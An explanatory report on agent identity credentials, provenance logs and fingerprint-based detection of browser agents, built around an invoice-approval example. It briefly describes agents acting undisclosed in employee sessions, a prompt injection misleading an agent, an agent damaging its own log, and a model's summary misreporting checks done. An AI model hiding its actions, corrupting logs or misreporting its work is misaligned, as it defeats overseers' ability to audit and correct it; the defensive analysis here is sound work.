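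Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. But more proposals are coming. Rijo reported in November that a new coalition, whose members remain unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF.

NIST's work was at an earlier stage in April 2026. Otsuka and colleagues report that its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence had published a concept paper with five focus areas but no implementation guidance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. Companies could learn NIST's priorities from this work but not yet use it to build a system.

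Commercial products have developed faster. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a similar product from Okta keep directories of agents, with approval and audit procedures like those for employees. South warns that such products work poorly together, so an agent may need a separate identity for each vendor's system.

Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations treated agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and others let them use people's credentials. When five agents share a key, nobody can tell from the key which of them approved an invoice.

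### Why an undisclosed agent might not need to comply

All these schemes depend on the agent presenting its credential. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognize browsing agents, argues that voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves. An employee who wants to pass off an agent's work as their own will not register the agent.

On the open web, this objection is largely correct. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) calls the declarations that vendors now offer as a courtesy "a liability for everyone else" until agents can prove what they are. Meunier and Major write that their protocol is for honest operators who want websites to recognize them, and that the lack of a cryptographic signature is no evidence that a sender is automated, human or evading anything. Most requests are unsigned, whether they come from people, old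 scripts or agents.

A company can make a missing agent ID more informative on its own systems. It can forbid agents to use human credentials and tie each human login to a person or device, for instance with a security key the employee must touch. Every request should then carry either an agent's credential or a login from a known employee's device. A request with neither, such as one from a script that found an old password, is suspect. A request with a proper human login and no agent ID is more likely than before to come from a person.

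Suppose a company processes 1,000 approvals, of which agents make 200. Agents identify themselves in 20 of these before the company introduces the rules and in 190 afterward. The detector from the first section flags 80% of agent actions and about 4.4% of human ones, and the company now runs it on every approval that lacks an agent ID.

| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent approvals with an ID | 20 | 190 |
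| Agent approvals without an ID | 180 | 10 |
| Human approvals | 800 | 800 |
| Share of approvals without an ID that came from agents | 18% | 1% |
| Agent approvals flagged | 144 | 8 |
| Human approvals flagged | 36 | 36 |
| Precision of the detector | 80% | 18% |

In this invented example, the company can be much more confident that an approval without an agent ID came from a person. But most of the detector's flags are now false, because few undisclosed agents remain. The ten that remain are also unlikely to be typical, since they include any that someone is deliberately hiding. The detector may catch fewer than 80% of those.

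Public services can't impose such rules on their customers' devices, but they can reward identification. In their 2025 paper on agent infrastructure, Chan and colleagues suggest "agent channels", separate entrances where agents face fewer limits but have to show an ID. Similar pressure helped encrypted web connections spread, as browsers began to warn people about sites without them. Rewards work on operators who have nothing to hide but do little about those who gain by appearing human, particularly since browsing agents can solve the CAPTCHA puzzles that sites use to keep bots out, as *FP-Agent* notes.

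The company's rules fail when an agent works inside a genuine user session. Suppose the employee touches a security key at 8:55 and opens the finance system, then starts a browser agent in the same window at 9:10, and the agent clicks "approve" at 9:16. The finance system receives the request from the right person's account, on the right laptop, in a session that began with a valid login. The security key proved who signed in, but not who or what clicked "approve" later. South considers it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's.

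*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, proposes limiting the action itself. A service can cap spending, ask the person for fresh confirmation before anything consequential, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the result. If the finance system required a new touch of the security key for each payment, an agent could not finish the approval alone, but the person touching the key might still not have read the invoice.

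A company can also block browser agents on the laptops it manages, but not on a customer's computer. Strict rules may even lead employees to run agents in their own sessions. If an agent ID takes three weeks to get, some will use a browser agent instead, because it takes a minute to open.

### Stolen credentials and copied agents

A thief who copies an ordinary token can act as the agent. A stricter method ties each token to a private key that the agent's software must also use. This stops a thief who has only the token, but not one who controls the computer where the key is stored. FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for banking and other high-risk services, requires this method.

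People can also lend an ID deliberately. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that an attacker's agent could pose as someone else's, and that investigators who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse an innocent user. They recommend against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

Copying is a particular problem with agents because the whole agent is data. If a developer copies an agent's folder and private key to a second computer, both copies can produce valid signatures. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that an instance is unique without binding it to hardware. Workload identity offers partial protection because SPIRE checks each running program and would not issue a certificate to a copy on an unknown machine.

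An ID scheme also has to define when a copy becomes a new agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session keep its ID when the user reopens it, because its history still affects what it does. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from there, the new branch should have its own ID with a link to the original. A version that someone has trained further should get a new system code. Users can easily break these links, for example by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

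A sub-agent may exist for only five seconds, but an auditor may ask two years later about a payment it made. The company therefore has to create the sub-agent's ID automatically and keep the information tied to that ID long after the sub-agent is gone.

### Who issues and revokes an ID

An ID is of little use to an investigator if no person or organization is accountable for it. South gives an example from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. MCP's approach to registration let any program sign itself up with a server and receive credentials, with no link to a real developer or organization. Such a credential can show that two requests came from the same program, but it doesn't identify anyone to contact about them.

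Outside certifiers don't necessarily solve this. Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing the checks it claimed to do. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. A company is better off issuing IDs for its own agents itself and naming an employee as the owner of each.

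The issuer also has to be able to withdraw an ID, but Web Bot Auth has no revocation procedure. An operator whose key has leaked can only remove it from the published list, and websites will keep accepting the key until their saved copies of the list expire. The sample list in Meunier and Major's draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a thief could use the key for up to a day after its removal.

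Delegation chains make withdrawing access even slower. If the invoice agent has passed restricted tokens to other agents without contacting a server, canceling its own access may not cancel theirs. South points to the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for notifying other systems of security events almost immediately, but those systems must support it. A simpler safeguard is to limit how many times an agent can use a token. If a token allows ten approvals, a thief can make at most ten, no matter how late the cancellation arrives.

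Canceling an agent's tokens also leaves its registration in place, so the agent may be able to get new ones. If an agent is compromised, South recommends deleting its identity and removing that identity from every system that accepted it.

### The case against requiring IDs everywhere

Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed agent IDs but argue against requiring them universally. They recommend limited experiments with IDs in settings where an agent could have large effects, such as making big financial transactions or contacting people. Even in those settings, they would let agents without IDs use a service, perhaps at a slower rate.

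People who run agents on their own computers have no AI company to vouch for them, so a strict identity requirement could shut them out or force them to use a large provider. A free, automatic issuer of agent credentials could reduce this problem, as Let's Encrypt did for the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. South sees a related danger of a two-tiered web, in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

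IDs also reduce users' privacy and can make attacks easier. Someone who learns which agent handles a company's payments knows where to send malicious instructions. And a service that deals with both agents and conventional programs can't easily require an ID from every automated visitor, because most conventional programs don't have one.

These objections are strongest for public websites. They are weaker for an internal finance system, where the company already decides which limited set of users may enter and a mistaken approval can cost a lot of money. A company could reasonably require an ID from any agent that approves its invoices but not from one that reads its public price list.

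## Recording which actions an agent took

An agent ID helps an investigator only if the systems the agent uses save the ID with each action. To reconstruct the 9:16 approval, the company needs a provenance log, which records the person, agent and tool that produced each action and the instruction that led to it.

### What an ordinary audit log contains

An audit log is a system's record of who did what and when. Google's *Drive log events*, the documentation for file storage in Google Workspace, lists typical fields, including the user's email address, the event (such as a view, edit or download), the document, the time, the network address and sometimes the device and app.

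Google defines the "actor" in this log as the user who performed the action, but its servers receive only a request with a valid credential for that user's account. A browser agent in an employee's open session sends the same session token as the employee, from the same laptop and network address, so the server logs the agent's actions under the employee's name.

The same agent can leave different log entries depending on how it accesses a file. When an outside app reads a file through Google's API, Drive logs "Item content accessed" and can name the app. A browser agent that opened the file on the employee's screen would probably leave an ordinary "View" entry. Drive may also log access to files that nobody chose to open, because Google's software may fetch nearby files in advance when a user previews one.

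Other actions leave no entry. Google warns that Drive does not log all activity. For example, Drive records no print event when someone prints an open Google Docs file.

### The fields a useful record needs

A log that can answer the three questions about the 9:16 approval needs about ten fields. The values below are invented.

| Field | Invoice example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
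| Principal | employee-4821 | Whose authority the agent used |
| Agent and version | invoice-agent, version 3 | Which product and settings to examine |
| Running copy | 7f3a | Which program to stop |
| Credential | Token 91c | What access to cancel |
| Instruction or task | "Clear this week's supplier invoices" | Whether the action fits the request |
| Tool call | approve_invoice, with its inputs | What the agent tried to do |
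| Object changed | Invoice 2207, pending to approved | What to reverse |
| Human approval | None | Whether a person reviewed the payment |
| Time | 9:16:08 | The order of events |
| Shared identifier | Request 58e-14 | Which entries in other logs belong to this action |

The version has to cover the agent's standing instructions as well as its model, because the same model behaves differently under different instructions. Otsuka and colleagues list a hash of those instructions as one way to identify an agent's configuration. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and it changes if the text changes. One configuration can run as thousands of copies at once, so the log also has to identify which copy acted.

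An investigator can't recover missing fields by running the agent again. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so a second run might reject the invoice that the first one approved.

The approval field is more useful if it includes what the person saw. South describes CIBA, a protocol that lets an agent request permission on a person's phone and continue other work while it waits. The request can include a message about the proposed action. A log that kept this message would show what the employee agreed to, such as "pay $4,800 to Northfield Supplies", rather than only that they said yes.

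### The 9:16 approval in three logs

If the agent has a delegation token that names both it and the employee, as described in the previous section, three systems each hold part of the record of its actions: the identity provider (the company's login server), the finance application, and the agent's own software.

| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9:10:02 | Identity provider | Issued token 91c to invoice-agent-7f3a, acting for employee-4821 |
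| 9:10:05 | Agent's software | Started run 58e: "Clear this week's supplier invoices" |
| 9:15:51 | Agent's software | Step 13: retrieved the purchase order for invoice 2207 |
| 9:16:07 | Agent's software | Step 14: called approve_invoice for invoice 2207 |
| 9:16:08 | Finance application | Approved invoice 2207 with token 91c, request 58e-14 |

The token number connects the finance entry to the login server's entry, and so to the employee and the agent. The agent may use one token for 20 invoices, so the request number is needed to connect the approval to a particular step. The agent's software creates the request number from the run and the step and sends it with the request, and the finance application saves it. An investigator can then search all the logs for that number, "58e-14".

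Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time. This works when an approval has no others close to it, but it fails if the agent is approving an invoice every second and the two systems' clocks differ by a few seconds, or if two copies of the agent are running at once.

If the agent's own log is missing, the other two still establish which agent approved the invoice and on whose authority. They don't show what the employee asked for, whether the agent looked at the purchase order, or whether a prompt injection had misled the agent.

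Much more information is lost if the agent had no token and worked in the employee's open browser session. The login server and the finance application then hold only the 8:55 login and the 9:16 approval, just as they would if the employee had clicked. Only records from the agent's software or the laptop could link the approval to an agent. A missing entry there would not prove that the employee clicked, because a different agent may have done it or the software may have failed to log the step.

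### Provenance formats and tracing

Logs are easier to join if they describe actions the same way. Many research systems build on PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or produces data, and an agent is whoever is responsible for the activity. A PROV agent can be a person or any software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

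Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend the standard with types for AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. Simplified, their format would describe the invoice approval like this:

```text
invoice 2207 (approved)   wasGeneratedBy      approve_invoice run
approve_invoice run       wasAssociatedWith   invoice-agent-7f3a
approve_invoice run       wasInformedBy       model call 14
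model call 14             used                prompt 14
```

An investigator can follow these links backward from the payment to the prompt, or forward from a forged supplier email to every payment it led to.

Souza and colleagues extended Flowcept, an open-source program for recording scientific computing, to record agents' actions. A developer adds a one-line marker to each tool and sends model calls through a wrapper that saves the prompt, the response and the model's settings. The researchers demonstrated the system on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An agent helps choose the print settings for each layer, and a bad choice for one layer can affect all the layers above it.

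The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The first version recorded only the agent's ID and name, although the format has room for version details, so some fields in the table above would be empty.

PROV is better at describing how an agent produced a result than whether the result was justified. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that PROV's relations cover much of what agents do but have no direct way to express that evidence supports or contradicts a claim. For example, a PROV record could show that an agent retrieved the purchase order before approving the invoice, but someone would still have to read both documents to discover that the prices didn't match.

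Software engineers use a related technique called tracing, which follows one request through many programs. Each step has its own ID, the ID of the step that caused it, and a trace ID shared by the whole task. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) names OpenTelemetry GenAI and OpenInference as standards that apply this kind of monitoring to model calls. It notes that these formats center on the model call or the agent's action and omit the user's own assessment. A trace can therefore show that the employee clicked "approve" but not whether the employee had checked the amount. The trace also ends at any system that doesn't save the trace ID, such as a supplier's website.

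### What Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Jira record

Companies rarely choose the format of their office software's logs, so they depend on what the vendors record. Microsoft and Google now record a good deal about agents built with their own tools and much less about other agents.

**Microsoft 365.** Microsoft creates an audit record when someone uses its Copilot assistant or an agent built with its tools. The documented fields include the agent's ID, name and version; the model; and the files and messages that Copilot accessed. For each file or message, the record can show whether Copilot read, created or changed it, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it.

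The record contains ID numbers for the prompt and response but not their text. For agents made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool, the text is in a separate transcript that another Microsoft product tries to retrieve. Microsoft also excludes some channels from logging. A single action can create several entries, so a count of entries may overstate how much an agent did. The log also records changes to an agent's settings, which helps an investigator work out how the agent was configured on a particular day.

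Agents that run under Microsoft Agent 365 have the most complete audit logs. An administrator can audit each instance "as you would a user", according to Microsoft, and the log includes the agent's interactions with people, tools and other agents.

**Google Workspace.** In August 2026, Google expanded its logs for Workspace Studio, a tool employees use to build automations called flows. According to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026), when a flow edits a file or sends an email, the Drive or Gmail entry now includes the flow's ID and owner. This applied only to flows created after the change, with support for older ones to follow.

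Administrators can decide whether colleagues see a flow's name or its owner's name on the flow's work. Quinney (2026) writes in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* that the audit log identifies both either way. A colleague could therefore mistake a flow's email for the owner's, while an administrator could find the flow in the log.

Google's *Workspace Studio log events* describes a true-or-false field called "By an agent", IDs for the agent and each run, and a "User approved" field that is either true or blank. The owner remains the "actor", so an administrator has to search by more than actor to separate the flow's work from the owner's.

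"By an agent" is also easy to misread. The documentation lists Studio flows as the only supported agents so far, so an action marked "false" may still have been taken by another company's browser agent. A flow can also follow fixed steps without a language model making any choices, so "true" does not guarantee that an AI agent acted.

Coverage also varies within a product. Google's *Gmail log events* notes that Gmail omits agent details from message delivery events, so someone tracing the 9:11 email through those events would not find the flow's ID. Google's AI assistant, Gemini, has a separate log, described in *Gemini for Workspace log events*. Each entry lists the user as the actor, but its presence in this log shows that Gemini was involved. Google (2025) also added a Gmail event that records when Gemini accesses message content.

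**Jira.** Atlassian's ticketing system, Jira, has agents called Rovo. When Atlassian announced agents in Jira, it promised that a ticket's history would include approved agent updates "alongside the rest of the work item history". According to a request on Atlassian's public issue tracker, the history names the user who invoked the agent, as in "[User] updated Story Points from 5 to 3", and gives no sign that an agent made the change, even when the agent has its own name.

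Atlassian's organization-wide audit log is more informative. According to Atlassian, it records the tool, action and user for each call that an AI tool makes through Atlassian's MCP server. However, Atlassian warns that if the AI tool connects with a shared API token, the log shows the token's account instead of the individual user. In June 2026, Atlassian began rolling out filters for the type of login and for actions that one account took on behalf of another (Atlassian, 2026). It has also begun testing separate agent accounts with a limited group of customers. Until those accounts are generally available, an investigator may have to compare a ticket's history with the audit log to find out whether an agent edited the ticket.

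### Making later changes visible

A person who can edit a log can remove an agent's name from it. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ joins the two. H is the hash function, and its result, hₙ, goes into the log with the new record. The first entry uses an agreed starting value. Because each hash depends on the previous one, changing an old record also changes the correct hash for every later entry.

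In a toy version, the records are payments of $4,200, $950 and $3,100. Starting from 0, each new hash comes from multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the payment and keeping the last three digits.

| | Original payment | Original hash | Altered payment | Recalculated hash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Entry 1 | $4,200 | 200 | $4,200 | 200 |
| Entry 2 | $950 | 350 | $650 | 050 |
| Entry 3 | $3,100 | 550 | $3,100 | 450 |

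Someone who changes $950 to $650 but doesn't update the stored hashes creates a mismatch at entry 2. The toy function is too weak for real use, since changing $950 to $1,950 would leave every hash the same. With a real function, such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to find a different record with the same hash.

An administrator who controls the whole log could still alter a record and recalculate every hash after it. They could also delete the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. The company can detect both if it regularly copies the latest hash to a system the administrator can't change. If it copies the hash once an hour, the administrator has up to an hour to rewrite new entries undetected.

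A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it was false. It would therefore have preserved the false entries caused by a bug described in Atlassian's *Automation audit log incorrectly reports "Agent invocation failed"*. The log sometimes recorded that a Rovo agent had failed when it had finished its work and the ticket had changed.

A chain also doesn't reveal actions that the software never logged. Atlassian's *Rovo Audit log*, a request for fuller records, reports that the organization's log captures Rovo activity inconsistently. The logged entries could still form an unbroken chain.

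### Logs from the agent and logs from the system it uses

The agent's software is usually the only source for the instruction, intermediate steps and failed attempts, but its records are also the easiest to lose. A developer who forgets to add Flowcept's marker to a tool gets no record of that tool, and a home-made script may keep no log at all. An employee who wants to hide an agent can delete its files. An agent with permission to change files on the laptop could damage its own log, by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Sending each entry immediately to a server that accepts additions but not edits reduces this risk.

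The agent's software should also log the tool calls it executes and the results it receives, rather than rely on the model's closing summary. The summary might be wrong, for example by listing all the purchase orders as checked when the model had checked only some.

The finance application's log is better evidence that the approval took place. The application records every approval it receives, whether from a person, a disclosed agent or an undisclosed agent, and none of them would normally have permission to edit the log. But the application records only the request it received, so the log won't identify an agent unless the request does.

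South suggests placing a gateway between agents and the systems they use. The gateway reads a token that names the employee and the agent, logs both, and can exchange the token for the simple key that an older finance application requires. This gives the company a detailed record without replacing the application. But the application's own log will show only the key's owner, so the two logs still need a shared request number. A browser agent in the employee's session doesn't present such a token, so the gateway could log only the employee's name.

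If the company keeps logs from both the agent and the finance application, an investigator can compare them and examine each mismatch. An approval under the agent's token with no matching tool call could mean that someone else used the token or that the agent's log is incomplete. A tool call with no matching approval could mean that the finance application refused the request.

### The cost of keeping logs and prompts

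Basic records are small, but prompts can take up a lot of space because the model's input at each step includes all the results so far. Suppose a run has 40 steps and each adds 5 kilobytes of text. Saving the full input every time takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 4,100 kilobytes, or 4.1 megabytes. Saving only the new text at each step takes 0.2 megabytes and preserves the same information, as long as the software logs any text it later removes or shortens.

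| What the company keeps for 1,000 runs a day | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic record of each step, 1 kilobyte | 0.04 GB | 7.2 GB |
| New text at each step | 0.2 GB | 36 GB |
| Full input at each step | 4.1 GB | 738 GB |

Even the largest of these invented totals fits on a laptop drive. Vendors' charges may matter more than disk space. Microsoft includes audit logs for its own AI products in its standard service but charges per record for many interactions with other companies' AI applications, including applications the organization never deployed. Records of those interactions are among the most useful when looking for undisclosed agents.

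Logs also expire. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, and its paid records for other companies' applications last just as long. Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* lists 180 days as the maximum for Gemini's logs. A company that discovers a false invoice after seven months will have lost these records unless it exported them or arranged to keep them longer.

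Keeping prompts creates a different risk. The invoice agent's prompts may contain suppliers' bank details, private email and any password an employee pasted in, so anyone who steals the log gets all of it. The law may also limit how long an employer can keep data about its staff. Microsoft lets administrators set the retention period for the text to zero days, which removes this risk but also the best evidence of what the employee asked the agent to do.

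A compromise is to put a hash of each prompt in the tamper-evident log and keep the text in a separate store for a shorter time. Deleting the text then leaves the chain intact, and if an employee later produces a copy of the prompt, the company can check it against the hash. Someone with access to the log could still identify a short prompt by guessing, such as by hashing "approve invoice 2207" and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to each prompt before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company stores the number with the text and deletes both together. After that, the company can check an employee's copy only if it includes the number.

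## Telling agents from people in browser sessions

An agent that works in an employee's open browser session leaves the same log entries as the employee. But a company's finance system receives more information than it logs, and a script on its pages could collect still more, including how the user types, scrolls and moves the pointer. Researchers have used this evidence to separate agents from people almost perfectly on test websites. The same methods are much less certain to work on the company's finance pages, because the tests covered few agents, tasks and people.

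### What a web application can observe

| Layer | What the application receives | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection comes from | On connecting |
| Connection setup | The encryption methods the browser offers, and their order | On connecting |
| Request headers | The browser's name and version, preferred language and the purpose of the request | With every request |
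| Browser properties | Screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores | Once a script on the page runs |
| Behavior | The timing of keystrokes, scrolling, pointer movements and clicks | Gradually, during the session |

Before encryption begins, the browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. Request headers can also expose software that imitates a browser imperfectly. Kang and colleagues found that 89% of requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, contained combinations of headers that no real browser would send. For example, the headers might indicate that a request is for an embedded image but did not come from any page.

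A browser fingerprint is the set of technical properties that a browser and its device reveal. A behavioral fingerprint is a pattern in how a person or agent acts, such as typing rhythm. Typing rhythm can also identify an individual employee, which creates separate legal problems.

### An agent in the employee's own browser

Checking the network address and the browser's name doesn't reveal an agent that runs on the employee's computer. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, recorded 1,383 visits to their test sites from six web agents, older automation tools and people. Agents that ran on a laptop used the laptop's own address, so none of their visits came from a data center. ChatGPT Agent, which runs on remote servers, used data-center addresses in 88% of its visits.

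The connection setup looked ordinary too. When Claude for Chrome, OpenClaw and Browser Use operated Chrome on the researchers' laptops, their connections had fingerprints that Chrome also produced when a person used it. This is expected, since the agents were operating a real copy of Chrome. Claude for Chrome is an extension that runs in the employee's existing browser, so the finance system receives the correct browser name, version, fonts and screen size.

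Fayolle and colleagues report that they could distinguish all six agents from people after adding headers and browser properties. But the human visits came from two of the researchers' own machines, so the comparison covered very little of the variety among ordinary users.

Some apparent differences between agents come from the computers they run on. In Kang and colleagues' study, the clearest difference in connection setup was the order in which browsers listed their encryption methods. Chrome changes this order depending on whether the processor has built-in support for one of the methods, so the order probably identified the type of machine, not the agent.

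### FP-Agent's test of seven agents

*FP-Agent* compared browser and behavioral fingerprints on a website that the researchers built for the purpose. They tested ChatGPT Agent, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent ran 1,000 trials, divided among booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum thread. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 human sessions. (Three repetitions of each task would have produced 504, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

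The researchers converted each session into 418 browser features and 50 behavioral features. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns categories from labeled examples, to assign each session to one of the seven agents or to a person. They used 80% of the sessions for training and the other 20% for testing.

| Features | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Browser | 0.80 | 0.82 |
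| Behavioral | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Browser features did worst because three of the agents shared fingerprints. On a Mac, Atlas, Claude and Browser Use all reported the properties of the same test laptop. The classifier labeled that fingerprint as Atlas, which had produced it most often. Agents on remote servers were easier to recognize. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri.

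No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students and the agents had used different computers. The paper warns that people and agents could share fingerprints in practice. On an employee's laptop they normally would, because the employee and the agent use the same machine and often the same browser. Only the behavioral features could then distinguish them.

### Typing, scrolling and pointer movement

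The agents entered text in several ways, and those that typed were much faster than people. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Time between keys | Time each key was down |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| People | Mostly typed | 120 | 97 |
| Skyvern | Typed, but filled in most of a long text directly | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 | 52.9 |
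| Claude for Chrome | Filled the field directly, or typed if told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with a keyboard shortcut | – | 66.6 |
| Comet | Pasted | – | 3.0 |
| Atlas | Pasted | – | – |

The times for ChatGPT Agent and Comet come from keyboard shortcuts, since neither typed its text. The gaps between keys in a 20-character supplier name would total more than two seconds for a person and about a hundredth of a second for Claude. The time between keys also varied far more for people, with a standard deviation of 79 milliseconds, compared with under 1 millisecond for every agent that typed.

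Skyvern, Manus and Browser Use often jumped to a particular part of the page in 0 milliseconds, probably because they had found its position in the page's code. The other agents mostly scrolled in short bursts, which would be consistent with examining a new screenshot after each one. People usually scrolled for longer, and the duration varied more. ChatGPT Agent was an exception among the agents, as its scrolls lasted longer and covered more distance on average than the students' did.

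The simplest difference between agents and people was how the pointer moved. A person's mouse produces a continuous stream of small movements on the way to a button, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to it and clicked.

Most of these differences seem to come from the software that operates the browser rather than from the language model. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude operating Chrome through Playwright, a common browser automation tool. Removing several features they had designed to capture the pauses while a model decides what to do next did not reduce detection. Two other features, how often the pointer moved and how much the length of clicks varied, were enough to catch every agent session. A detector of this kind recognizes the automation tool, so it could fail if a vendor replaced the tool and kept the same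 model.

### The multi-layer study

Kang and colleagues examined more layers than *FP-Agent* but far fewer sessions. Their seven test pages included a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel and a confirmation that arrived up to three seconds late. They ran six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) 30 times each. They also recruited 30 people and ran 30 sessions with each of three conventional crawlers, for 300 sessions in total.

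In each round of testing, they held back one session of each kind and trained a classifier on the other 29.

| Evidence | Overall accuracy | F1 for people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 |
| Connection setup | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| Request headers | 82.0% | 0.95 |
| Behavior | 100% | 1.0 |
| All of these | 100% | 1.0 |

The two 100% scores cover only the agents and the people, because the crawlers did not run the script that recorded behavior. Connection setup or headers alone identified every crawler. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly identical connections and headers, and neither kind of evidence ever correctly identified Google's agent, but behavior distinguished all three.

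The classifier seems to recognize people well from connection setup or headers, but all 30 participants used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so it may have learned to recognize the laptop. When the researchers removed features that could identify a particular computer or network, the F1 score for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 with connection setup and from 0.95 to 0.94 with headers. With behavioral features, it stayed at 1.0.

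The F1 score of just over 60% after three requests was based mostly on connections and headers, because the visitors had done little by then. The score is an average over every kind of visitor, so confusing two agents lowers it as much as confusing an agent with a person. It therefore doesn't show how well a website could separate agents from people that early. An agent in the employee's own browser would leave even weaker early evidence, since its connection and headers would match the employee's.

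### What near-perfect scores show

A detector can make no mistakes on 30 people and still have a fairly high error rate. One that wrongly flags 9.5% of all people has about a 5% chance (0.905³⁰) of making no mistakes on 30 people picked at random, so Kang and colleagues' result can't rule out a false-flag rate of almost 10%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after n trials without an error is about 3 ÷ n.

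*FP-Agent* tested its classifier on about 109 human sessions, which by the same rule would allow a false-flag rate of nearly 3%. Even that is optimistic, because the rule assumes independent trials and these sessions came from only 56 students. Each student contributed about ten sessions in total, and the paper describes no step to keep a student's sessions together when splitting the data. Almost every student therefore probably appeared in both the training and test sets. The agents' test sessions were also repeats of the same tasks on the same machines. The score measures how well the classifier labels new sessions from visitors in its training data, which is easier than judging a new employee.

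The researchers also ran a harder test, in which they trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behavior only | F1, browser and behavior |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The classifier did much worse on an unfamiliar task when it used only behavior. Adding browser features recovered most of the lost performance, but the agents had used the same computers for all three tasks, so those features could still identify them. The features would be less useful on computers that were not in the classifier's training data. The paper does not report how many of the new errors confused agents with people, which a finance department would need to know.

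*FP-Agent*'s classifier can only assign one of its eight categories, so it might label a new agent as a known one or as a person. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors on people and simulated bots, but no agents, and then tested them on 1,025 sessions of Claude using a browser. Three of the detectors classified 30%, 34.5% and 39.1% of those sessions as human, and the fourth classified none as human.

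Once the researchers added an "agent" category and trained the classifier on examples of it, detection was perfect in all 30 repetitions. This is encouraging for known agents, but the study tested only one, Claude. The human data came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, while Claude filled in forms, logged in and read pages. Detection remained perfect after the researchers removed the features most closely tied to those tasks. But the human and agent recordings also came from different software, and the classifier may still have relied on that difference.

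### People who look like agents

Neither *FP-Agent* nor Kang and colleagues report testing people who use accessibility tools, password managers or remote desktops. These tools could produce some of the patterns that distinguished the agents from people.

- A blind employee who uses a screen reader may move through a page entirely by keyboard, so the pointer never travels to a button. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once.
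- A password manager fills fields without keystrokes, much as Claude for Chrome did.
- On a remote desktop, the browser runs on a server. The finance system then receives the server's screen size and fonts, and the network may deliver the employee's keystrokes in bursts.

*FP-Agent* shows how much a computer can distort keystroke timing. Browser Use's code waits 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each one down for 1 millisecond. The website recorded averages of 5.3 and 10.2 milliseconds, respectively, probably because the browser processed the events in batches. A slow remote connection might also distort the recorded timing of a person's typing.

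Ordinary habits can also cause false flags. The most important behavioral feature in *FP-Agent*'s combined classifier was whether a session included a paste, but people who process invoices routinely paste invoice numbers. In research by the internet company Akamai, the people a model mistook for agents tended to be those who opened a page, clicked one link and left. An employee who follows a link in a notification, approves one invoice and closes the tab behaves much the same way.

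### Agents that change

A detector can become outdated when a vendor updates its agent. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during *FP-Agent*'s data collection, probably because OpenAI had changed the underlying system. Typing behavior may change too. ChatGPT's agent pasted text in *FP-Agent* but typed it one character at a time in Kang and colleagues' later study. Skyvern typed at least some of its text in the first study but produced almost no keystrokes in the second. The studies used different versions and setups, so the cause is unclear, but a detector that relied on pasting to identify ChatGPT's agent would have missed it in the second study.

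An agent's instructions can also change how it enters text. In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its reply and not paste it, but only Claude changed its method. It still typed far too fast for a person, but one sentence in the prompt had removed the feature that distinguished it in the other two tasks.

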